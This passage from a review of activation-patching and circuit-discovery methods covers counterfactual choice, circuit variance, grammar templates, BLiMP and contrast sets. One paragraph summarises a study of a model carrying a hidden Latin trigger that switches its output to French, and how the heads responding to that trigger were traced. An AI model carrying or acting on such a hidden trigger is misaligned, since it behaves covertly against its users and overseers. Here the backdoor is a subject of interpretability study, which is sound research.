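That may be right, but the comparison mixes two changes. The swap reverses which name is repeated, while noise on the second "John" leaves no name repeated. A network working normally might well divide its attention between Mary and John if nothing in the sentence favored either name. A real sentence in which Bob gives the apple would separate the explanations, because it also repeats no name but contains no noise. If the name movers divided their attention there too, and restoring the S-inhibition heads again recovered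 only about half the difference, the noise would not be the cause. Zhang and Nanda describe their evidence as tentative.

### Which words to change

The second row of the table comes from the same kind of sentence, but with "Mary" and the first "John" corrupted instead. The method now detects all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), two of which it had missed before, but it no longer detects any S-inhibition heads. The other heads in that row, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely.

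Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that different corruptions trace different information. Changing the second "John" traces how the model determines which name to output, while changing the first two names traces where it handles the names themselves. When measured by logit difference, the results depended far more on which words were changed than on whether noise or a swap was used. A researcher who changed only one set of words would have missed some components with either method. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions.

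Other tasks gave no consistent pattern. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on arithmetic. For the swaps, they replaced the two numbers in the problem with random ones. In addition and subtraction, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise, by up to a factor of four, the reverse of the result for facts. In multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Results obtained with noise therefore can't be discounted by a fixed factor.

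Noise did worst on a task in which GPT-2 small continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The heads detected with noise were mostly different from those detected when "01" replaced "45", and they poorly matched the heads found in earlier studies. But those studies had also used "01" as their counterfactual, so their agreement with the swap results is weaker evidence for the swap than it appears.

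Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped words wherever a good match exists, and noise as a fallback. They explicitly do not claim that results from noise are "illusory or overly inflated". Researchers can also pair noise with a control made of real tokens. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a hidden nine-token Latin trigger. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, then restored the attention heads of four early layers one at a time. Each head recovered at most about 3% of the preference for French. When they repeated the test with the trigger's nine tokens in random order, the effects of all 128 heads were close to zero. This suggests that the heads respond to the trigger itself rather than repair noise in general. The control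 doesn't show whether the percentages would be the same if ordinary words had replaced the trigger.

### Sampling error and a changed question

Swapping in real words removes the random noise from the input, but scores still vary from one pair of sentences to the next. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation by computing the exact score of every connection in GPT-2 small for each pair separately. Across pairs, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean.

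The results vary because a connection matters more for some pairs than for others. This isn't measurement error in the usual sense, since repeating the calculation on the same pair gives the same number. Averaging over many pairs gives a fairly precise estimate of the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 independent pairs is 0.5/√100, or 5% of the mean.

When a method builds a circuit by comparing each connection's average score with a cut-off, a small error can change whether a connection near the cut-off is included. This problem is worse with the fast approximations that researchers use on larger models, because their scores often have a standard deviation greater than the mean.

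To see how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, and used each one to find a circuit. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the index was 0.80, which means circuits of equal size would share about 89%.

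Oddly, rewording the prompts disturbs a circuit less than resampling the prompts does. The two averages don't cover the same tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, but the pattern also holds for IOI in GPT-2 small alone, where the index was 0.67 under resampling and 0.89 under paraphrase. The authors suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of wording, even though the particular connections vary with the sample.

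Many of these circuits are also small. In one of the Llama models, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections. Two seven-connection circuits that differ in a single connection have an index of 6/8, or 0.75, so a few borderline choices about which connections to include can produce a low index.

Méloux and colleagues then returned to Gaussian noise and varied its amplitude in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed as the amplitude rose, and the overlap between them was most erratic near 0.2. A plausible reason is that weak noise leaves the answer intact, strong noise reliably destroys it, and noise in between destroys it on only some draws.

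More random draws at a fixed amplitude would reduce the sampling error. Changing the amplitude changes q(x′|x), so the experiment then measures which components carry the effect of a larger or smaller disturbance. The circuits at amplitudes 0.1 and 2 could therefore differ even if a researcher estimated both perfectly.

### Real sentences and mixed runs

Zhang and Nanda favour swapped words because both sentences are then ordinary text and produce ordinary internal states. This is true of the base and counterfactual runs, but the result comes from the patched run, which mixes the two and can reach a state that no sentence produces, as the example of the duplicated component showed.

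Grant and colleagues give a small example in which this goes wrong even though both inputs are natural. A layer holds four numbers, and the network's decision depends on the sign of h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄. On every natural input, h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel out and the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
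| Counterfactual input | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Base input with the counterfactual's h₂ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Patching h₂ alone moves the output from 1 to −1, which is the counterfactual's output. A researcher would reasonably conclude that h₂ carries the decision, but h₂ has no net effect on the decision for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, so the example shows that a natural pair of inputs can mislead, but not how often this happens.

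A patch can also have side effects that an experiment doesn't detect. In another of Grant and colleagues' synthetic networks, the patch leads to class A, as intended, but also partly activates a route to class C. Normally, the network produces class C only if a separate signal from the context reaches 1, but after the patch any signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts with a weak signal would see just the intended effect. Testing every context isn't feasible, so Grant and colleagues advise researchers to try several and to report how far their patches move the network from its natural states.

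Many unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the vector h by a matrix W, then any displacement v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. A displacement can also be harmless if later layers depend only on whether a value is positive or negative and the patch does not change its sign.

To remedy this, Grant and colleagues propose the training penalty described in the previous section. For each patched vector, they average natural vectors that have the properties the patched one is meant to have, then penalise differences in position or direction between the patched vector and that average. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. Across 30 trained alignments, those with less divergence tended to work better on classes that were not in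 the training data.

That is encouraging, but the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful displacements. Even a small displacement can still activate a hidden route. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell which displacements are harmful.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score the answers of other models), includes a check meant to automate the distinction. It records each component's outputs on ordinary inputs, fits a Gaussian to them, and flags a patched value if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for the spread in each direction, is more than 2. A flagged value counts as harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in output, and as pernicious otherwise.

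Neither rule looks safe. For a component with 64 output values, natural Gaussian vectors lie about √64 = 8 from the mean on this measure, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them unless the researcher rescales the distance for the number of values. The size of an effect is also a poor guide to whether it is spurious, because a legitimate patch can have a large effect and the hidden change in the class C example has no effect in the contexts where the researcher looks.

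*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes a more useful approach by comparing the position under study with a control. It measures how far patching, noise and steering (adding a chosen vector) moved the internal states of Gemma 3, a Google model. All three kept the vectors close to their original direction and their lengths within the natural range. This alone is weak evidence against general disruption, because vectors from different trials already had cosine similarities of about 0.997 or more. The better evidence is that the interventions moved the vectors about as far at the control position, the next token, but had a markedly different effect there on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would probably have had similar effects at both positions.

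### States that single patches never reach

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, describe a limitation of patching one component at a time that remains even if the mixed states are all harmless. Circuit explanations often reuse the effect of a single patch. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, the explanation tends to rely on the head still contributing 0.5 after an earlier head changes. Single patches generally can't test this.

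In an invented example, head A feeds head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Both start at 0, and B copies A, so b = a unless the researcher overwrites B. Patching A moves both numbers along the line b = a, while patching B changes only b, along the line a = 0. Single patches on this base input can reach only those two lines, however many counterfactual sentences the researcher uses.

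Two possible rules for the output are b and b + a(b − a). The extra term in the second rule is zero when b = a or a = 0, so the rules give the same output on both lines.

| Intervention | a | b | Output if the rule is b | Output if the rule is b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 1 and B to 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

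Only the joint patch distinguishes the two rules. Better counterfactual sentences would not do so, because a sentence supplies the new value for A and the network then determines the value of B.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches can miss when the connections between components are this simple. They consider every rule that is a polynomial of degree 3 or less. With two components, such a rule has 10 free coefficients and single patches impose 7 independent constraints, which leaves 3 coefficients (30%) undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 40 coefficients (71.4%) undetermined.

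Connections in real transformers are less regular. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and found that single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of rules in the class, though often only weakly. In 171 of the 185 runs, the kind of interaction in the example would have produced a mean-square signal more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single patching.

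Whether such an interaction exists is a separate matter, and they propose a direct test. Let Y(u, v) be the output when the researcher sets A to u and B to v, with 0 standing for a head's original output. The test computes

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed, T is zero. In the example, the rule b gives 3 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 0, and the other rule gives 5 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = 3. An ordinary patch of A doesn't give Y(u, 0), because B recomputes its output, so the researcher has to do a separate run with B held at its original output.

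Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. In the median run, the root mean square of T over the states tested was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Some states had much larger values, and the largest in each run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small values in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of their values of T were too close to the computer's rounding error.

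For these heads, reusing a single-patch effect looks reasonable on average. But S-inhibition heads are thought to act mainly by changing what the name mover attends to, and therefore what it copies, and the test leaves out this route because it fixes the name mover's output. The test also requires two more runs of the model for every state tested.

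## Pairs built from grammar templates

Many of the swapped-word pairs described so far come from templates. A template is a sentence with gaps and rules for filling them, and a short script can use it to generate thousands of pairs whose two sentences differ in one chosen way. Researchers had already used such pairs to test language models on grammar, so a good deal is known about the pairs' weaknesses.

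### How a template makes a pair

A template for subject-verb agreement might be "The [noun 1] to the [noun 2]". Each gap has a list of nouns in their singular and plural forms. A script then builds a pair in three steps.

1. Draw a noun for each gap, such as "key" and "cabinet", and choose whether each is singular or plural. This gives the base input, "The key to the cabinets".
2. Flip the number of the first noun and leave everything else alone. This gives the counterfactual input, "The keys to the cabinets".
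3. Count the tokens in both sentences and discard the pair if the counts differ.

The output metric can then be the difference between the logits of "is" and "are".

Equal token counts keep the positions in the two runs aligned. "Key" and "keys" are one token each, so "cabinets" is the fifth token in both sentences. If the plural of a rarer noun took an extra token, every later word would shift by one position, and the researcher would overwrite the vector for "to" with the vector for a plural ending. The simplest remedy is to keep only words that are a single token in both forms, but this leaves most rare words untested.

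Templates suit patching well in other respects. The researcher knows exactly which word changed, knows both right answers in advance, and can generate as many pairs as the experiment needs. The proposal distribution is also explicit, which is unusual. In this example, q(x′|x) gives probability 1 to the same sentence with its first noun switched between singular and plural.

Whoever writes the template decides which sentences count as near each other. Two sentences are near if they differ in one feature that a linguist, or the researcher, considers a unit, but the network may divide language into different units. To a linguist, "key" to "keys" and "mouse" to "mice" are the same edit, but a model might handle regular and irregular plurals in different places. The template also fixes everything its author did not think of varying, such as the distance between the subject and the verb.

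### The BLiMP benchmark

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses templates to cover most of the textbook topics in English grammar that minimal pairs can illustrate. It contains 1,000 generated pairs for each of 67 contrasts, called paradigms. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

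The vocabulary has over 3,000 entries, each labelled with grammatical and semantic features that the script uses, such as whether a verb needs an object and what kind of noun can be its subject. The script still produces some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible and any difference in probability must come from the grammar.

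Twenty native speakers checked the labels by choosing the better sentence in each of five pairs from every paradigm. The majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, and individual speakers agreed 88.6% of the time. Two other paradigms failed this check, so the benchmark leaves them out. The speakers saw 335 of the 67,000 pairs, or 0.5%. This sample is probably enough to catch a faulty template, since all the pairs in a paradigm have a similar structure, but it would miss an occasional bad combination of words.

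Validation of this kind shows that people hear the contrast the linguist intended. It is of limited use for testing a model's internals, because interpreting a patching experiment also requires knowing which property of the sentence the model responds to, and human judgements of the output can't show this.

The pairs also need rework before anyone can patch with them. In the casserole example, the two sentences differ in the verb, which is the word the model should be predicting, and one of them is ungrammatical. Patching between them would partly trace how the model reacts to bad grammar. A researcher who wants to know how the model chooses the verb would need to end both sentences just before it and change the subject instead. Paired sentences can also differ in token count, because BLiMP measures length in vocabulary entries, and "visit" and "drop by" each count as one entry.

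### Passing without grammar

A template can make a test too easy. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) examines BLiMP's six paradigms for subject-verb agreement. In four of them, the subject is right next to the verb, so a model only has to learn which neighbouring words go together. The other two put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore pass all six by making the verb agree with the first noun, a rule that is wrong for English in general.

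They also ran a baseline with no access to sentence structure, a 5-gram model that predicts each word from the four before it. They trained one version on words and another on parts of speech, using transcripts of speech to and by children, and compared both with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same text. At least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on 21 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms according to the paper's text, and on 23 according to its table. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with simpler vocabulary, at least one beat it on 11 of 23 paradigms.

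BabyBERTa is a weak model, so this does not show that large models rely on word sequences. A 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words of news scored 61% on BLiMP overall, against 82% for GPT-2, and fell far below chance on the agreement paradigms with a distracting noun. GPT-2 must therefore be using more than short word sequences. However, this comparison does not rule out the "first noun" rule, which gives the right answer even when there is a distracting noun.

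Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also doubt that odd sentences are harmless. Zorro contains "the lie on the foot is flat", where "lie" is a noun. They point out that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast instead of cancelling out. In patching, too, a component that responds to surprising combinations of words could be active in both runs and change how later components respond to the edit.

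In a patching experiment, a component that tracks the first noun could be mistaken for one that tracks the subject, as the nearest-noun component was in the invented example. A few well-chosen sentence structures will distinguish the two. The correct verb is singular in each row below.

| Sentence so far | Subject | First noun | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | singular | singular | singular |
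| The key to the cabinets | singular | singular | plural |
| The keys that the guard | singular | plural | singular |
| The keys that the guard near the doors | singular | plural | plural |

The second row separates the subject from the nearest noun, and the third separates it from the first noun. Only the sentence in the last row rules out both shortcuts. Its counterfactual would change only "guard" to "guards". A component that tracks the subject should respond to that edit but not to an edit to "keys" or "doors".

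### Rare words

BLiMP consists mostly of common words. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 BLiMP paradigms at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per paradigm at each level. Their common nouns, verbs and adjectives occur about 3 to 300 times per million words, their rare ones about 0.25 to 1.6 times, and their very rare ones 0.016 to 0.16 times. A rare version of a pair might contrast "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" with "All fitters are toiled by most laymen".

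The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the grammatical sentence.

| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3 | 76.9 | 75.7 |

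The models assigned much lower probability to the sentences with rare words, but their preference for the grammatical version hardly weakened. Accuracy was 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones, and the larger model in a family did not always have the smaller drop.

The changes behind this average differed by type of contrast. Contrasts that depend on visible word endings, such as agreement, stayed stable or improved slightly. The median change for word-form contrasts was +0.4 points, against −2.7 for syntax and −2.8 for semantics. The largest losses came in contrasts that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether "toil" can be passive or whether "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun) refers to a woman.

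Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, found a much steeper decline. They tested small models trained on only 10 million or 100 million words, using pairs that contained words rare in the training text. For the models trained on 10 million words, accuracy fell by about 21 points on average from frequent to rare words, and by about 13 points on agreement alone.

These results are compatible because "rare" means something different in each. Algayres and colleagues included words that appeared only once in the model's training data, or whose exact form never appeared there. Even the rarest words White and Arase used would occur about 16,000 times in a trillion words of ordinary text. A template with only common words therefore leaves more untested in a small model with little training data than in a large recent one.

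Even if accuracy stays stable, the model may use different components for different words. "Keys" is a single token, so the embedding that enters the first layer could already encode that it is plural. The tokenizer may split a rare plural into several tokens, and the model then has to combine the ending with the rest of the word to determine that it is plural. A component may therefore matter for only one of the two words. This difference may be minor, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that differed with word frequency but worked in much the same way. Testing for it requires multi-token words, which the usual equal-length check tends to exclude.

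### Circuits from different templates

So far the evidence has come from models' outputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked at the circuits directly in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences from 15 pairs of templates. They scored each connection by moving the input gradually from the counterfactual to the base sentence and adding up the connection's contribution along the way. They then set the circuit size so that faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1.

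The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Noise in the scores can't easily explain this, because it would have lowered the overlap within groups too.

Wu and colleagues also saw template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M, and in both models on IOI and on the task of continuing a range of years. The evidence from these last two tasks is harder to interpret. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small contained about 20% of all connections and still missed the faithfulness target. The paper lists only one sentence pattern for the year task, so differences between the circuits for that task can't come from a change of wording.

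They also tested models trained on code, with tasks such as closing a quotation with the right quotation mark. For circuits containing about 5% of the connections, the average Jaccard index between templates was 0.21 to 0.38 on the quotation task and 0.32 to 0.45 on a task about "else" and "elif". Two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03, so the circuits for different templates overlapped much more than chance would predict, but were far from identical.

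Some of the code models were sparse, meaning that training had forced most of their weights to zero. Wu and colleagues had hoped sparsity would push a model towards one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates did rise as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may just mean that a model with fewer connections has to reuse them.

They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because a task can be worded in unlimited ways and a circuit found on some wordings may not apply to others. For the same reason, they warn that changing a circuit to steer the model's behaviour could have unpredictable effects on unfamiliar wordings.

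For example, they took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on a pair that contrasts "The teachers the parent" with "The teachers the parents". The circuits for the two templates had 712 and 754 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared about 164 connections. On the plural sentence, the full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular verbs, but with the first template's circuit, singular verbs got 0.22 more than plural ones.

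Wu and colleagues read this as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction, but a simpler possibility is that the circuit carried nothing useful. Everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the singular sentence, so such a circuit would leave the model with its ordinary preference on that sentence, presumably for a singular verb. They do not report that preference for this pair, so the result shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not that it acted backwards. Transfer worked fairly well in the other direction, where the circuit for the "teachers" sentence gave a plural preference of 0.26 on the "senators" sentence, against 0.35 for the full model.

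The templates also differ in which noun the verb agrees with. In some, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]", it agrees with the first noun, and in others, such as "The [nouns] that the [noun]", it agrees with the last. A model with a separate shortcut for each would produce two groups of circuits. In all 15 patterns, the subject is either the first noun or the last, so they can't show whether GPT-2 small also has a more general rule.

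In three of the patterns, the edit changes a verb as well as the subject. In the "senators" sentence, "senators like" becomes "senator likes", so the model could choose the next verb by matching it to the earlier one, without using the noun. The circuit for this pattern might then differ from the others because the edit is confounded by this second clue.

Other tests of rewording found more stability. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but their test was milder because they compared circuits averaged over many prompts rather than circuits for single sentences, and they left out agreement, the task with the sharpest split here. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text. In one case, rewording the instruction left 75% overlap between circuits, slightly more than the 65–70% between circuits from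 two halves of the same data. Renaming the labels in the prompt, such as the heading above each text, lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

Components seem more stable than the connections between them. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it, a larger change than most paraphrases. On average, 73% of the attention heads that represented the task in words were the same for both. A claim that a certain head takes part in a task may therefore still hold when the template changes, even if a claim about its connections does not.

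### Whether a circuit works on other prompts

Overlap doesn't show whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this directly with four tasks and three models. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, changing the grammar, the subject matter or the complexity (for example, three people instead of two in IOI). They found a circuit for each variant and measured its faithfulness on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

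| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one of the circuits works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 | 0.45 |

Pairs in which only one circuit transfers are the most common, and they have almost the same overlap as pairs in which both do. The Jaccard index, which measures this overlap, is evidently a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that two different mechanisms share some parts.

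The totals depend heavily on one task, entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. In this task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. A Qwen model's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In contrast, all nine pairs from a task of continuing repeated sequences transferred both ways, so some variation in the prompts evidently makes no difference to the mechanism.

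Researchers often respond to template effects by averaging over many templates and checking that the resulting circuit is faithful. Rai and colleagues show that this check is too weak. They mixed sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity-binding prompts and looked for a single circuit in a Llama model. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the circuits found on each task separately. But the circuit for sums scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on sums. The mixed circuit had combined parts of the two separate circuits, and 98% of its connections belonged to at least one of them. A circuit found with 15 agreement templates could also pass the faithfulness test while combining several mechanisms.

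### Studying clusters of prompts

Researchers can look for families of prompts that the model processes in similar ways if one circuit per task is too few and one per prompt is too many to be useful. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for every prompt, grouped similar circuits into clusters, and studied the most typical circuit in each.

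Their method finds a circuit without patching or counterfactual inputs. An attention head computes how much one position attends to another by comparing vectors at the two positions. The method breaks those vectors into contributions from earlier components, then removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends to the chosen token. It repeats this for earlier heads, working back towards the input. The removed contributions, which the paper calls signals, form the connections of the circuit.

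They applied it to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two orders of names. The right answer, Mary, comes first in the opening pair of "Mary and John … John" and second in "John and Mary … John". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of names, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller clusters that followed the wording. A researcher who chose templates based on GPT-2's behaviour would therefore vary the order of names and miss the effect of wording in Pythia.

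In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 copies the answer in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, several earlier heads add a signal to it that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses that signal to find the name. When the right name comes first, head 9.9 uses more general cues about repeated structure. Testing components alone would identify the same head in both cases but would not show that it finds the name differently.

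This is useful support for Wu and colleagues, because the method uses no counterfactual, so the choice of counterfactual can't explain the differences between clusters. It isn't a full replication, though, because the method explains where heads attend but not what led an MLP block to produce its output. A language model also wrote and graded the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful description. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive.

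Rai and colleagues propose a similar procedure that does use counterfactuals. They score every connection for each prompt, cluster the prompts by their scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. The procedure separated different tasks cleanly, and it put the two variants in different clusters in all seven cases where neither circuit had transferred. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts, so the procedure detects large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

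Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. This would avoid grouping different mechanisms together, but it would also make "this circuit performs the task" true by definition. The interesting question is then how broad the set is, which a researcher can investigate by testing the circuit on templates that weren't used to find it.

### Applying grammar rules to natural sentences

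Researchers can also make controlled edits to natural sentences instead of artificial ones. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) did this with sentences from two collections of real Spanish text. One example is "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code"). Making the programmer a woman requires changing the article and the adjective as well as the noun, which gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código".

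The algorithm uses a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. It works through the tree from the top.

1. At each noun, copy the sentence and change that noun's gender or number. For gender, use only nouns for people and animals, because the gender of a word like "puente" (bridge) is fixed.
2. If the noun is the subject and its number has changed, change the verb to match.
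3. Follow the links from the noun to its article and adjectives, and change those too.
4. Leave all other words alone. "El código" keeps its masculine article because it doesn't depend on "programador".

Amini and colleagues used the pairs to measure how gender and number affect the vectors inside Spanish and multilingual models. For gender, they subtracted the noun's vector in the feminine version of each sentence from its vector in the masculine version, then averaged the differences. They compared this with a simpler estimate, which subtracts the average noun vector in originally feminine sentences from the average in originally masculine ones. The simpler estimate also includes the effects of other differences between the two groups of sentences, such as their topics.

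The paired estimates from the two collections pointed in nearly the same direction, while the simpler estimates varied more. In the Spanish GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for more than half of the variation that the edits produced. In the multilingual BERT and RoBERTa models, the main direction accounted for nearly 20%. Classifiers that predicted a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence were right more than 90% of the time on the original text, but only about 60% of the time when the test included edited sentences. The high accuracy on the original text was a false positive, apparently because the classifiers had learned which topics tend to go with which gender.

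For gender, the natural pairs also gave a noticeably different direction from 2,740 template pairs. Amini and colleagues conclude that templates give biased estimates for natural text. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how these template pairs were made. They were machine translations of English sentences, with "handsome" or "pretty" added before the noun to force the right gender. If the translations of those adjectives differ in more than their endings, the edit changes meaning as well as gender.

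Counterfactuals made from natural sentences can be unnatural too. The algorithm turns "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") into a sentence about a man giving birth. Amini and colleagues deliberately accept such sentences because they break the usual link between grammatical gender and meaning. In a test of model internals, however, a component may respond to the surprising content rather than to the gender. Leaving these sentences out would reduce the surprise but restore the link, so it would help to report results with and without them.

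Some of the edits are also ungrammatical. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 edited sentences correct, with 76% for gender and 70% for number. Errors this frequent could bias the estimates. A template with a carefully checked word list should produce very few grammatical errors.

The longer chain of changes also makes patching harder. "Programador" and "programadora" may split into different numbers of tokens, which would misalign the words that follow. Amini and colleagues avoided this by comparing vectors at the noun instead of copying them between runs. Because the article, noun and adjective change together, a component that only detects "la" would respond just as strongly as one that represents the noun's gender. Distinguishing the two would require another edit that changes only one of these words, which in Spanish usually produces an ungrammatical sentence.

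## Pairs edited by people

A short script can make a singular subject plural, but no simple rule turns a bad restaurant review into a good one or makes one sentence contradict another. People can make these edits easily. Researchers published two procedures for collecting such edits in 2019 and 2020, one using experts and the other crowd workers. Both were meant for testing or training text classifiers, and neither involved examining a network's internals. The resulting pairs are still an obvious source of counterfactual inputs for concepts like sentiment, which templates handle badly.

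### Edits by experts

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model can score well on an ordinary test set by learning the habits of the people who wrote the dataset's examples. In SNLI, for instance, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. The test set has the same pattern as the training set, so it can't reveal that a model relies on the pattern.

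Their remedy is the contrast set, which is a test example together with a few small edits that usually change the right answer.

1. The dataset's own authors list the abilities that the dataset is supposed to test.
2. They draw examples from the test set.
3. They edit each example by hand so that it tests one of those abilities. They don't look at a model's answers while editing, because that would steer them towards the weaknesses of one model.
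4. They count a model as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets the original and every edit right.

In one example, a caption for two photographs describes two chow dogs of similar colour in one of the photographs. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes the caption false. Another example changes "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the phrase beginning with "with" describes the demanding instead of the talks.

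Formally, a contrast set is any sample of inputs x′ whose distance d(x, x′) from the original input x is below some limit. Gardner and colleagues leave d undefined and rely on the expert to judge which inputs are similar but meaningfully different. The proposal distribution q(x′|x) therefore depends on which inputs the expert happens to think of.

They built contrast sets for ten datasets, with up to about 1,000 examples in each. An edit usually took one to three minutes, but about 15 for grammatical parsing. The table gives half of the results, as scores out of 100.

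| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about numbers in a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases in English parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| Captions for pairs of images (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

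Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3 on the original film reviews and 93.9 on the edited ones, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. But on one reading task, the human score also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4. The models were BERT and its contemporaries, so the drops in their scores are now of historical interest.

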